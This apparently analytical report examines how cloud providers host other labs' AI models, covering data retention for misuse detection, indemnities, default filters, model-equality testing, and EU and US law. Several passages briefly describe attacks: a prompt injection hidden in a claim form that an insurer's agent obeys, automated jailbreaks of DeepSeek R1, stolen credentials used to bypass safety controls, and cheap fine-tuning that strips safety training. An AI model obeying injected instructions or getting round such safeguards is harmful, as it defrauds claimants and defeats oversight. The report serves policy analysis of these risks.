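EFS was not ready when Anthropic announced it, so the company let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until it was. AWS set this exception to end on Bedrock on 31 December 2026. For several months, some of Anthropic's largest customers could therefore use the models without the stored records that Anthropic had argued it needed to detect the most sophisticated attacks.

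The risk was smaller than for the general public. Classifiers still checked requests as they arrived, and the exception covered only a company's internal business applications and could be withdrawn by Anthropic. People at a large bank are also unlikely to set up an account for an attack. But the bank probably has credentials worth stealing, and Anthropic gives credential theft as one of its main reasons for keeping records.

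### OpenAI's terms, Google Cloud and Foundry

AWS keeps less of the traffic to OpenAI's models. For all but four open-weight models, it stores only the requests that a classifier flags, keeps them for up to 30 days, and analyses them automatically. Eligible customers can ask AWS to store nothing. OpenAI receives none of the stored text.

If a classifier flags 1 in 1,000 of the insurer's 10,000 daily requests, AWS would store 300 requests at any time, compared with 300,000 for Fable. That is much better for the insurer's privacy, but if the 300 reveal an attack, an investigator cannot check the other 299,700 to see how it began.

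| Model and cloud, November 2026 | What the default record contains | Where it is | Alternative for eligible customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable on Bedrock | All traffic | AWS | EFS |
| Claude Fable on Google Cloud | All traffic | Google Cloud | EFS |
| Claude Fable on Microsoft Foundry | All traffic | Not stated by Anthropic | Temporary zero retention, with EFS planned |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | Flagged traffic only | AWS | Zero retention on request |

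When Google runs Claude, it also operates EFS and keeps the data in its own environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. For OpenAI's models, Google has said only that it plans to add zero data retention.

Foundry's customers have fewer options. In late November, EFS was still "coming soon" there. A company with zero data retention on Foundry normally has to open a separate Azure subscription to use Fable. In the 23 October version of *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic promises that stored data stays in AWS or Google Cloud, but makes no such promise about Foundry. Microsoft refers Claude customers to Anthropic's data-processing terms, so Anthropic may well hold the data itself.

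### Would competitors follow?

Anthropic wrote in a mid-August risk report that its data retention rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). It kept the rule at that point because it considered stored data essential for stopping attacks that span several requests.

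OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the problem but did not follow its approach. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, said that risks often emerge "when you look over time at multiple interactions". On 19 August the company announced that it still expected to serve its most advanced models to businesses without keeping their data. It was testing Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related conversations and sends OpenAI a narrow signal about the type of activity, without the text. The data can stay on the customer's machines, or on OpenAI's machines under encryption keys that the customer controls.

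Anthropic announced EFS less than two weeks later. OpenAI's announcement can't have been the only cause, because Anthropic must already have been working on the design with its customers. Still, there is a limit to what one lab can require. Anthropic could impose the retention rule on every cloud that sold Claude, but not on OpenAI, and Anthropic's customers could buy OpenAI's models on the same clouds.

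### Does looking across requests catch anything?

The best evidence comes from Anthropic. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on ai.rud.is, Anthropic reported that attackers had used compromised accounts and credentials against the customers who owned them, and that it had caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. The claim is plausible, since security teams have long kept logs for this purpose. But the number caught is hard to interpret without knowing how many attacks the same checks missed or how many innocent customers they flagged.

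Anthropic also points to an operation against roughly 50 organisations, described in its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026). An AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The operation supports the argument that a single request can reveal very little. It is weaker evidence for the new rule, because the cases in the report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the rule does not cover.

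Anthropic has also not shown that it needs 30 days. It writes that effective detection requires storage "for a meaningful period of time", but Help Net Security notes that it gives no reason for choosing 30 days. If a week of storage would catch nearly as much misuse, the insurer could store 70,000 claims at a time instead of 300,000. Anthropic could help settle the question, without naming anyone, by publishing how old the earliest useful request was in each attack it caught.

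### Are the new reviewers better or worse?

Customers' privacy has improved since 9 June. The insurer can now use Fable without letting anyone at Anthropic or AWS read its claims. But the insurer's security staff, who now read the flagged conversations, know less about the model than Anthropic's reviewers did. They may never have seen an attempt to get around Claude's refusals, whereas someone who has seen hundreds may recognise the next one.

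They can, however, tell whether the programmer whose credentials made a request was on holiday that week, and whether the company had asked for a test of its network. When credentials are stolen, this information probably matters more than knowledge of the model, and the insurer has strong reason to act quickly because it is the victim.

The insurer has less reason to act on misuse when the harm falls on someone else. Suppose the software flags an employee who seems to be using Claude to break into a competitor's systems. Confirming the misuse could lead to a lawsuit and the loss of access to Fable, so a manager might prefer to call it a false alarm. Anthropic cannot read the conversation to check. AWS's reviewers are more independent of the employee, but AWS earns money from the insurer's use of Bedrock.

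Under EFS, the customer has to provide staff to review the queue of alerts, which is easier for a large bank than for a small company that bought Claude to save on labour. None of the published terms sets a time limit for reviewing a Safety Case.

Anthropic can make up for some of this. It receives alerts from many customers, so it may notice that ten companies have had the same alert in a week, a pattern none of them could see alone. It could also notice a customer that dismisses every case.

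The comparison also depends on what customers would otherwise have done. Many regulated companies had refused to use Fable on the June terms, and OpenAI was offering them advanced models with zero data retention. Without the option to review their own alerts, these companies would probably have used another lab's model, where nobody was yet examining their requests together for signs of misuse.

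## What do the clouds promise about the safety of the models they host?

A cloud that hosts another company's model makes promises about data and service, but hardly any about how the model will behave. Its promises depend on who sells the model, and two models in the same catalogue can have different sellers.

### Who sells the model

Anthropic sells Claude on Bedrock, while AWS sells Alibaba's Qwen models there, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. An insurer that uses Claude on Bedrock therefore accepts a contract with Anthropic, even though AWS runs the model. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in which AWS classes other developers' models as "Third-Party Content". AWS's service terms (2026) make customers responsible for using these models lawfully and within AWS's Responsible AI Policy.

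Microsoft sells some models in Foundry, including xAI's Grok and certain Llama and Mistral models, under its own terms. It monitors their use, and its staff may read content that its automated systems flag. Customers must register their intended use of any model that Microsoft designates as limited access, and Microsoft can suspend them without warning if they use it for anything else.

Other developers' models in Foundry are "Non-Microsoft Products", which customers use under the developer's terms. Microsoft is not a party to those terms. Claude is presumably one of these products, since Microsoft refers Claude users to Anthropic's data-processing terms. But since June 2026, Microsoft has required customers to follow its own code of conduct when they use any model in Foundry, according to the licensing consultancy SAMexpert (2026).

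Developers add conditions even to models that Microsoft sells. Microsoft's model-specific terms let xAI enforce its acceptable use policy directly against customers. Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, requires customers to filter or review what the models produce, monitor their own users for abuse, cut off anyone who breaks the rules, and indemnify the company if someone sues. These terms leave four of the six safety duties to the customer.

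Oracle disclaims the most responsibility in writing. In terms that took effect in September 2025, Oracle (2025) disclaims "all warranties, indemnities, and liabilities" for third-party AI and for the output of its AI services, as far as the law allows. It promises to review AI systems for safety, privacy and accuracy before deploying them, but it defines third-party AI separately and doesn't make clear whether the review covers a model such as Grok.

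### What the indemnities cover

An indemnity is a promise to pay if someone else sues. The indemnities customers get for AI mostly cover copyright and similar claims. An indemnity may cover the insurer if its assistant reproduces a page from a medical textbook and the publisher sues, but it won't if the assistant leaves out an injury and a claimant loses money.

Google and Amazon offer this protection for their own models. The foundation models on the April 2026 list from Google Cloud (2026) are all Google's, and AWS's definition of the services it covers, as quoted by ConductAtlas, names a series of Amazon's Nova models. For other models, customers mostly depend on the developer:

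| Model and cloud | What the developer covers | What the customer covers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude on Bedrock | Intellectual property claims | Claims about its inputs, or about use that breaks Anthropic's rules |
| Mistral's models on Foundry | Intellectual property claims | Claims about use that breaks the terms |
| Llama on Foundry | Nothing in Meta's added terms | Any outsider's claim about its use of the model |
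| Black Forest Labs' models on Foundry | Nothing in its added terms | Claims about outputs, misuse and the customer's own application |

Except for claims covered by its indemnity, Anthropic limits its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and excludes lost profits and other indirect losses. At the June 2026 price of 2.25 cents per summary, an insurer that has Claude Opus 4.8 summarise 10,000 claims a day pays about $82,000 a year. If one bad summary led to a $500,000 judgment against the insurer, the insurer could recover at most $82,000 from Anthropic, and probably nothing, because Anthropic supplies the outputs "as is" and makes the customer responsible for checking them.

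The limit doesn't apply to either side's indemnity. If the insurer's staff used Claude to harm someone and the victim sued Anthropic, the insurer could owe far more than $82,000. The limit also doesn't bind the victim, who never signed the contract.

### What "shared responsibility" leaves out

Cloud companies have long split responsibility for security with their customers. The cloud company secures its buildings, machines and the software that runs the service, while the customer secures its data, passwords and access settings. AWS is responsible if someone breaks into a data centre, but the insurer is responsible if it leaves a database open to the public.

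This works when only one side is at fault, but an AI agent's mistake may not be one side's fault alone. Suppose a fraudster hides an instruction in a claim form, and the insurer's agent obeys it and approves the payment. Anthropic trained the model that obeyed, and the insurer let it approve payments without a person checking. AWS's machines worked properly, and nobody stole a password. Dave Vellante and Krista Case argue in SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) that companies using agents need to agree in advance on what each agent is allowed to do, who can halt it, how to find out what it did and who bears the cost of a mistake.

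Software companies that build agents on other companies' models often tell customers that they can't guarantee a model they don't own. An article on Mondaq, a site for legal commentary, compares this to their earlier attempts to avoid responsibility for cloud outages. They eventually accepted much of that risk because they could prepare with backup systems. A change to the model is harder to prepare for, because the service stays up while the agent's decisions get worse.

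According to the article, software companies should make promises about what they control, such as what the agent may do, how it protects data and what records it keeps. That is reasonable, but a small customer may have little power to negotiate such promises.

The clouds sell tools for controlling AI agents. Forrester analyst Madelein van der Hout told Observer that AWS can give an agent its own identity, restrict what it can reach and record what it does. She added that a customer who gets the machines, the agent software and the security controls from one provider still needs a way to test whether the controls work.

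### Do the clouds' safety frameworks cover hosted models?

Microsoft, Amazon and Google have each published a frontier safety framework, which is a company's plan for testing its most capable models for dangerous abilities and deciding what to do if it finds them.

Amazon's framework, published in February 2025, is the clearest about its scope. Amazon promises not to deploy "frontier AI models developed by Amazon" that exceed its risk thresholds without suitable safeguards. That covers Nova but not Claude or GPT. Microsoft's framework, from the same month, covers Microsoft's own most capable models. Its checks begin during pre-training, when only the developer can carry them out. Google DeepMind's framework, published in May 2024 and since revised, also describes how the company tests and protects the models it develops. Oracle has no known framework.

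The three companies, but not Oracle, also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to manage risks when "developing and deploying their frontier AI models and systems", and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The word "their" suggests that the commitments cover a company's own models, and Amazon read it that way when it wrote its framework. However, "deploying" could also describe what AWS does when it puts Claude on Bedrock.

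In September 2026, an Amazon spokesperson said companies should release powerful models only once they are fully safe and thoroughly evaluated, according to Asianet Newsable. Amazon's own framework does not extend that far, at least in its 2025 text.

This gap matters less for Claude, which Anthropic's own framework covers, than for models whose developers have no framework. DeepSeek was not among the Seoul signatories, so when American clouds listed its R1 model in January 2025, neither DeepSeek nor the clouds had a published framework that covered it.

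### Which filters are on by default?

Models are trained to refuse some requests, and they keep that training on every cloud. The clouds differ in what they add:

| Service | On by default | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry, models sold by Microsoft | Filter for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence | Weaker filtering of high-risk content, with Microsoft's approval |
| Foundry, Claude | No filter from Foundry | Microsoft's content-safety service |
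| Amazon Bedrock | Automated detection of abuse | Guardrails, which block content that the customer chooses |
| Google Cloud, Gemini | Blocking of child sexual abuse material | Adjustable filters for other harms, and Model Armor, a separate filter |
| Oracle | No added filter | Guardrails for harmful content, personal data and malicious instructions |

The entries for Claude, Google and Oracle reflect the companies' documentation in late 2025. Labs can add filters too, as Anthropic does for Fable.

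If an insurer's assistant runs on a model that Microsoft sells, and the insurer switches it to Claude in the same Foundry account, the assistant could therefore lose a filter even though nobody turned one off. Default filters protect customers who never think about the settings, and those customers are probably the least likely to add a filter themselves.

### Is the hosted model the one the lab tested?

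A lab's safety tests apply to the model it tested, but a host might serve a slightly different one, for instance by storing the weights less precisely so that the model needs fewer chips.

Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin of Stanford University developed a way to check this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They send the same prompts to a host and to a reference copy of the published weights, collect several answers from each, and measure how often two answers have the same character in the same position. Let *a* be the average match between two reference answers, *b* the average match between two of the host's answers, and *c* the average match between one of each. The test calculates

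a + b − 2c

If both copies behave the same way, the three averages should be about equal and the result close to 0. If *a* and *b* are both 0.6 and *c* is 0.5, the result is 0.2. Chance also produces small differences, so the researchers compare the result with the one they get from two sets of reference answers. With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected altered models 77 per cent of the time.

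In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses to which customers send requests, for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave measurably different answers from those Meta's weights produce. Different software or settings can cause this, so the result doesn't show that the hosts were dishonest or the models less safe. Customers relying on Meta's safety tests would still want to know that a hosted model answers differently.

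The test needs a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders can't get for Claude or GPT. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Will Cai and colleagues, 2025) also found that tests based on a model's answers struggled to detect slight compression, and that a host could defeat them by swapping the model on only some requests.

Hosts can also make a model's answers worse by accident. In September 2025 Anthropic disclosed that it had found a bug that sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts, which degraded the answers. On Bedrock, the bug affected up to 0.18 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

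### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Microsoft added it to Foundry nine days later. Microsoft said R1 had passed through "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations", meaning that testers had tried to make it misbehave, but it published no results with the announcement. Microsoft's content filter was on by default. AWS let customers deploy R1 themselves from 30 January, recommended that they add Guardrails, and began running the model for them in March.

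On 31 January researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a test of R1 with 50 harmful prompts. They used an automated method to get around the model's refusals, and R1 complied with all 50. OpenAI's o1-preview complied with 26 per cent. The researchers tested R1 without Microsoft's filter, so their result doesn't show how many of the prompts the filter would have blocked.

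The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that an updated R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak. The American models tested for comparison complied with 8 per cent.

Microsoft responded by releasing its own retrained version of DeepSeek's R1 in April 2025. In May its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the company had altered R1 to remove "harmful side effects", but he gave few details. He also said Microsoft barred its employees from using DeepSeek's own app because of concerns about data and propaganda. Foundry still carries DeepSeek's models.

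### Grok on two clouds

In mid-May 2025 xAI's Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated replies on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the model's instructions. Microsoft announced Grok 3 for Foundry five days later, and Oracle (2025) announced its own Grok listing on 17 June.

Oracle made the next version, Grok 4, generally available on 23 July, about two weeks after Grok's posts praising Hitler, while Microsoft held the model back until late September because of its own test results. Oracle's *xAI Grok 4 (New)* describes the model's features, limits and regions, but includes no safety results.

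The posts were weak evidence about the model the clouds would sell, because xAI gives Grok different instructions on X. Microsoft's tests were better evidence, and Oracle may have run unpublished tests of its own. Still, a business that Microsoft turned away in August could have used Grok 4 through Oracle.

Oracle also had less control over the model. It first passed requests for Grok 3 to servers that xAI hosted elsewhere, as Oracle's *xAI Grok 3* explains. Grok 4 runs in an area of an Oracle data centre set aside for xAI, but xAI manages the model. According to Oracle's *Generative AI Service FAQ*, the service uses zero data retention, so neither company has a stored record to check for misuse over time.

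In January 2026 regulators in several countries investigated Grok because users of X had made sexualised images of real people with it. Neither Microsoft nor Oracle is publicly known to have withdrawn Grok as a result.

### A stolen password

Suppose a software company sells insurers an agent that reads claims and emails claimants. The agent uses Claude on Bedrock through the software company's AWS account. A thief steals an insurance employee's password, logs in to the agent, and uses it to find claimants' details and write emails that trick them into sending him money.

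Thefts like this already happen. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used credentials stolen from customers to bypass the safety controls on OpenAI's models in Azure and had sold the access to others.

The insurer has a contract with the software company, which has separate contracts with AWS and Anthropic. AWS and Anthropic also have a contract with each other, but its safety terms are not public. The software company may pass some conditions on to the insurer. For example, in Hyland's *Third Party* (2026), a software vendor tells its customers that AWS's and the model developers' terms apply to models it provides through Bedrock.

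| Duty | What the published contracts provide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The software company must judge whether Claude's outputs suit its product | Whether anyone tests the agent against a thief with a valid login |
| Filtering during use | No filter required for Claude on Bedrock | Whether the software company adds one |
| Detecting misuse | AWS may run automated checks | Who is at fault if the checks miss the theft |
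| Cutting off access | Anthropic may suspend the software company for misuse | Who must stop the thief, and how quickly |
| Reporting incidents | The software company must promptly tell Anthropic if its own account is compromised | Who must tell the insurer, the claimants and other users of the model |
| Paying for harm | The software company covers Anthropic if its users' misuse leads to a lawsuit | Who pays the claimants |

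The reporting duty may not apply, because the thief has the insurer's login to the agent and the software company's AWS account is still secure. Anthropic could therefore hear nothing from the software company while the thief uses Anthropic's model to commit fraud.

The thief is harder to detect than when the insurer uses Bedrock directly. If the software company uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the alert goes to its staff, who don't know that the employee whose password the thief is using is on holiday. They have to ask the insurer, and neither Anthropic's nor AWS's published terms require the insurer to answer quickly.

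The software company can disable the one login. If Anthropic suspends the software company instead, every insurer that uses the agent could lose access to it, and Anthropic accepts no liability for their losses. Anthropic and AWS therefore have a reason to hesitate before suspending a customer, which is the strongest measure they have.

Whether the software company has to cover Anthropic for what the thief did depends partly on whether he counts as a "user". Anthropic defines users as the software company's own customers and end users, and the thief is neither in the ordinary sense, so the software company could argue that it doesn't have to pay. Anthropic could reply that its customer is "responsible for all activity under its account", including the thief's.

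The insurer's contract with the software company could close several of these gaps by requiring a person to approve any email that asks for money, setting a deadline for disabling a stolen login, and stating who compensates claimants. Mondaq suggests similar controls, including transaction limits and a way to switch the agent off. Claimants would still have no contract with the software company, AWS or Anthropic, so they would have to rely on the general law to recover money from any of them.

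## What does the law require of a cloud that hosts someone else's model?

Most AI laws put their duties on the company that developed the model, so a cloud that only runs the model has few duties under them. A cloud that substantially changes the model can take on more duties, and ordinary liability law may apply to it even if it changes nothing.

### Roles in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates models and systems separately. Claude is a model. The insurer's claims assistant, which is built around Claude, is a system. Of the four roles that could matter to a cloud, three exist only for systems, according to the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*:

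| Role | Who has it | Covers models? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name | Yes |
| Deployer | Whoever uses it professionally | No |
| Importer | An EU company that places it on the market under a non-EU company's name | No |
| Distributor | Anyone else in the supply chain who makes it available in the EU | No |

"Placing on the market" means supplying something commercially in the EU for the first time, whether or not anyone pays. The law firm Freshfields interprets the deployer role as not covering general-purpose models.

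A cloud can still be the provider of a system. When Microsoft builds an OpenAI model into Copilot, OpenAI is the provider of the model and Microsoft is the provider of Copilot. The Act's main duties for importers and distributors apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that price life insurance. The EU has postponed those rules to December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

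### Duties for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks. As a rough test, the European Commission includes models that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, and that took more than 10²³ calculations to train. The provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

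If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Commission presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause harm on a large scale. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on.

Protecting a hosted model's weights depends on the cloud. When Claude runs on Bedrock, Anthropic has the legal duty to protect the weights, but AWS controls the machines, so Anthropic has to get AWS's help by contract.

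The Commission also regards theft of a model's weights as a serious incident. If someone copied Claude's weights from AWS's machines, Anthropic would have to report it, though AWS would probably find out first. The AI Act doesn't require AWS to tell Anthropic, but NIS2, an EU cybersecurity law, requires cloud companies to report significant incidents to national authorities and, where appropriate, to affected customers.

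### When changing a model makes a company its provider

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that uploads its model to another company's repository remains the provider. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation and are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) describes the guidelines' examples of placing a model on the market as useful but not sufficient to decide every case.

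A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original's computing power, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

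The new provider of an ordinary model has to document only its own changes. If the original posed systemic risk, the new provider must also assess and reduce the risks of the modified model.

### What the Commission can enforce

Providers have had these duties since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, order the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

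These powers target providers. The European Commission's *Article 91*, for example, directs requests for information about general-purpose models to their providers. The Commission could order Anthropic to withdraw Claude from the EU, and Anthropic would then have to get AWS, Google and Microsoft to stop offering it.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, because he represents providers before the office.

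Some requests asked about security, outside testing and how providers monitor their models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The questions about monitoring are hard to answer for a lab whose model runs on Bedrock, because AWS handles the model's traffic.

The AI Office also supervises systems built on a model developed by the same company or another company in its group. It would therefore supervise a Google assistant built on Gemini, while national authorities would generally supervise a Microsoft assistant built on an OpenAI model.

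Companies that build systems on someone else's model can complain to the Commission if they think the model's provider has broken the rules, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The insurer could do this if it built its own assistant. A cloud that only lists the model probably could not, because it has not built a system.

### Three cases

#### A closed model, listed unchanged

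Suppose AWS offers Claude to European customers exactly as Anthropic supplied it. Anthropic is the provider because it developed the model and sells it under its own name. AWS hosts the model and bills customers, but it didn't develop Claude or have it developed, so hosting it gives AWS none of the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

When a model is first released in the EU through a cloud, that release places it on the market, but the Commission treats the developer that supplied the model as the provider. Anthropic would therefore still be the provider of Claude if the model appeared on Bedrock first.

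AWS may have a duty because of what its customers build. Once the high-risk rules apply, if the insurer builds a high-risk system to price life insurance, the suppliers of its components and tools will have to agree in writing what information and technical help they will give. Those suppliers could include AWS as well as Anthropic.

#### An open-weight model from a lab with no EU presence

Suppose a Chinese lab publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, and a cloud runs the model in Frankfurt. The lab is the provider wherever it is based, because it made the weights available in the EU.

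If the licence is free and open-source and the model doesn't pose systemic risk, the lab doesn't need an EU representative or have to write documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The cloud's customers could therefore be using a model for which the Act requires neither the developer nor the cloud to give them technical information.

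Ergo probably fails the licence test for the exemption, even though anyone can download its weights. Amazon requires larger companies to make a separate agreement before they sell access to the model. The Commission says that requiring a commercial licence for particular uses is an example of a term that disqualifies a model.

If a lab with no office or assets in the EU ignores its duties, the Commission may struggle to collect a fine. It could order the lab to withdraw the model, but the cloud would still have its own copy, and the Commission's powers over model providers don't let it order the cloud to delete that copy.

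The lab could also clearly exclude the EU from the places where people may distribute or use the model. Under the guidelines, a company that still builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU becomes the model's provider. This would include a cloud that sells a chatbot based on the model. It is less clear whether the rule covers a cloud that only sells API access, because it may not have built a system.

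#### A fine-tuned model under the cloud's own name

Microsoft's retrained version of DeepSeek's R1 shows how high the one-third threshold is. DeepSeek trained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters at a time. A common estimate of the calculations needed is

6 × parameters × tokens

which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Microsoft would pass a third of that by training the model on another 4.9 trillion tokens. It actually used about 460,000 examples. If each was 2,000 tokens long, the total was 920 million tokens, less than one five-thousandth of the threshold.

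By this measure Microsoft is not the provider of its version, although it changed the model's behaviour and renamed it. The new name alone does not make Microsoft the provider, because a provider must also have developed the model or had it developed. Under the rules for high-risk systems, however, a company can become the provider of a system by putting its own name on it, and the original provider must then cooperate with that company, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains.

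The one-third threshold could miss dangerous changes that use little computing power. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported undoing much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. The Commission could still call such a change significant, because computing power is only an indicator. But its FAQ describes the threshold as if it were the whole test, and a cloud could cite that in its defence.

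It can also be unclear who made the change. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through an API, the customer chooses the training examples but does not hold the weights. The Commission says control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified the model.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, which it defines as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

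These larger developers must publish a safety framework. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These incidents include loss of control that causes death or injury (Mayer Brown, 2025).

Hosting someone else's model does not by itself bring a company under SB 53. Amazon could be covered for a frontier model it trains itself, but not for selling Claude.

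SB 53 is less clear about fine-tuning. It adds the computing used for later fine-tuning to that of the original training run, so a cloud that fine-tuned a lab's frontier model might count as having trained one, even if it added very little computing. SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's one-third threshold to rule this out.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely resembles California's SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It too applies to developers, so it doesn't cover a company that only hosts models. Illinois's SB 315 appears to take the same approach.

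### Checking who rents the machines

California nearly gave cloud companies duties of their own. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered large clusters of connected machines able to perform at least 10²⁰ calculations a second. A cluster running at that speed could complete a training run of 10²⁶ calculations in about 12 days, though it would take longer in practice because real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum.

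The bill would have required the operator to record a customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and to assess whether the customer intended to train a model covered by the bill, before the customer could use enough computing power to do so. The operator would also have had to keep these records for seven years and be able to promptly shut down the machines the customer was using. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Its replacement, SB 53, has no customer checks and, according to the law firm ZwillGen, leaves out many of the bill's stricter requirements.

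The US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

The reporting duty was based on an order by President Joe Biden that President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks have a firmer basis in an order that Trump himself signed in January 2021. The department is not publicly known to have issued a final rule.

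Neither proposal was designed for customers who only use hosted models. SB 1047's checks applied to customers with enough computing power for training. The federal proposal covered services that let customers run software they choose, which describes a rented server better than a subscription to Claude on Bedrock. An identity check also wouldn't stop someone who had stolen the insurer's credentials, because AWS would already have verified the insurer.

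### How a host could have to pay for harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive determines who compensates an injured person for some kinds of harm, a question the AI Act doesn't settle. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless.

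A cloud's position under the directive can be quite different from its position under the AI Act:

| Case | Provider of the model under the AI Act | Cloud's likely position under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, unchanged | The lab | Distributor, liable if it fails to identify the responsible company in time |
| Open-weight model from a lab outside the EU | The lab | Possibly the importer, and liable as one |
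| Fine-tuned model sold under the cloud's name | Usually the original developer | Manufacturer |

These are interpretations of a new law that courts have not yet applied to hosted models. In the second case, a patient harmed by a foreign model's dosing advice might be able to claim compensation from the cloud instead of pursuing the lab abroad. In the last case, the cloud counts as the manufacturer because it markets the product under its own name, however little it changed the product.

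The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses. A claimant whom the insurer wrongly refuses to pay would need another legal basis for seeking compensation.

#### American courts

American law is less settled, because courts have often treated software as a service, and strict product liability doesn't apply to services. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old user.

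The judge also allowed claims against Google, which had supplied Character.AI with cloud computing. Former Google employees had founded the company, and the family argued that Google had helped build the chatbot and knew of the danger. The case is therefore weak evidence about the liability of a cloud provider that only rents out machines. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the question.

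A victim could also sue a cloud for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Suppose a check would cost a cloud $100,000 a year and lower the chance of a $50 million loss by one percentage point. The check would prevent $500,000 of expected harm, five times its cost, so a court might find the cloud careless for not doing it.

A cloud's best defence is often that it didn't know about the misuse. AWS loses that defence if an insurer reports that a thief is using the insurer's account and AWS leaves the account open. But courts in many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

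#### Immunity for online intermediaries

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. For example, it protects a social network when a user posts a lie about a neighbour. It doesn't cover a company that helped create the information.

A cloud could argue that the lab's model wrote the answer at the customer's request. A victim could reply that nobody had provided the answer before the cloud's own machines generated it. The victim seems to have the better argument, but no American appeals court is known to have decided the question. A site that only stores weights uploaded by others has a stronger claim to immunity, at least for the files.

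The EU exempts hosts from liability for information they store for customers, as long as they don't know it is illegal. Jennifer Cobbe and Jatinder Singh, of the University of Cambridge, concluded in *Artificial Intelligence as a Service* (2021) that companies selling AI through the cloud lack this protection when customers use it illegally. They wrote before the Digital Services Act of 2022, but that law kept the exemption in much the same form. Running a model also involves much more than storing a customer's files.

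Cobbe and Singh also argue that cloud providers and their customers are often joint controllers under data protection law, meaning they decide together why and how to process personal data. If so, and the insurer's assistant unlawfully exposes a claimant's medical records, the claimant could seek full compensation from either company, unless that company proves it was in no way responsible.

### Should hosts have more duties?

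The main argument for giving hosts more duties is that governments can enforce rules against them. There are only a few large clouds, they have offices and assets in the EU, and they know who pays for each account. When a foreign lab ignores a regulator, the host may be the only company that can stop people in the regulator's market from using the model.

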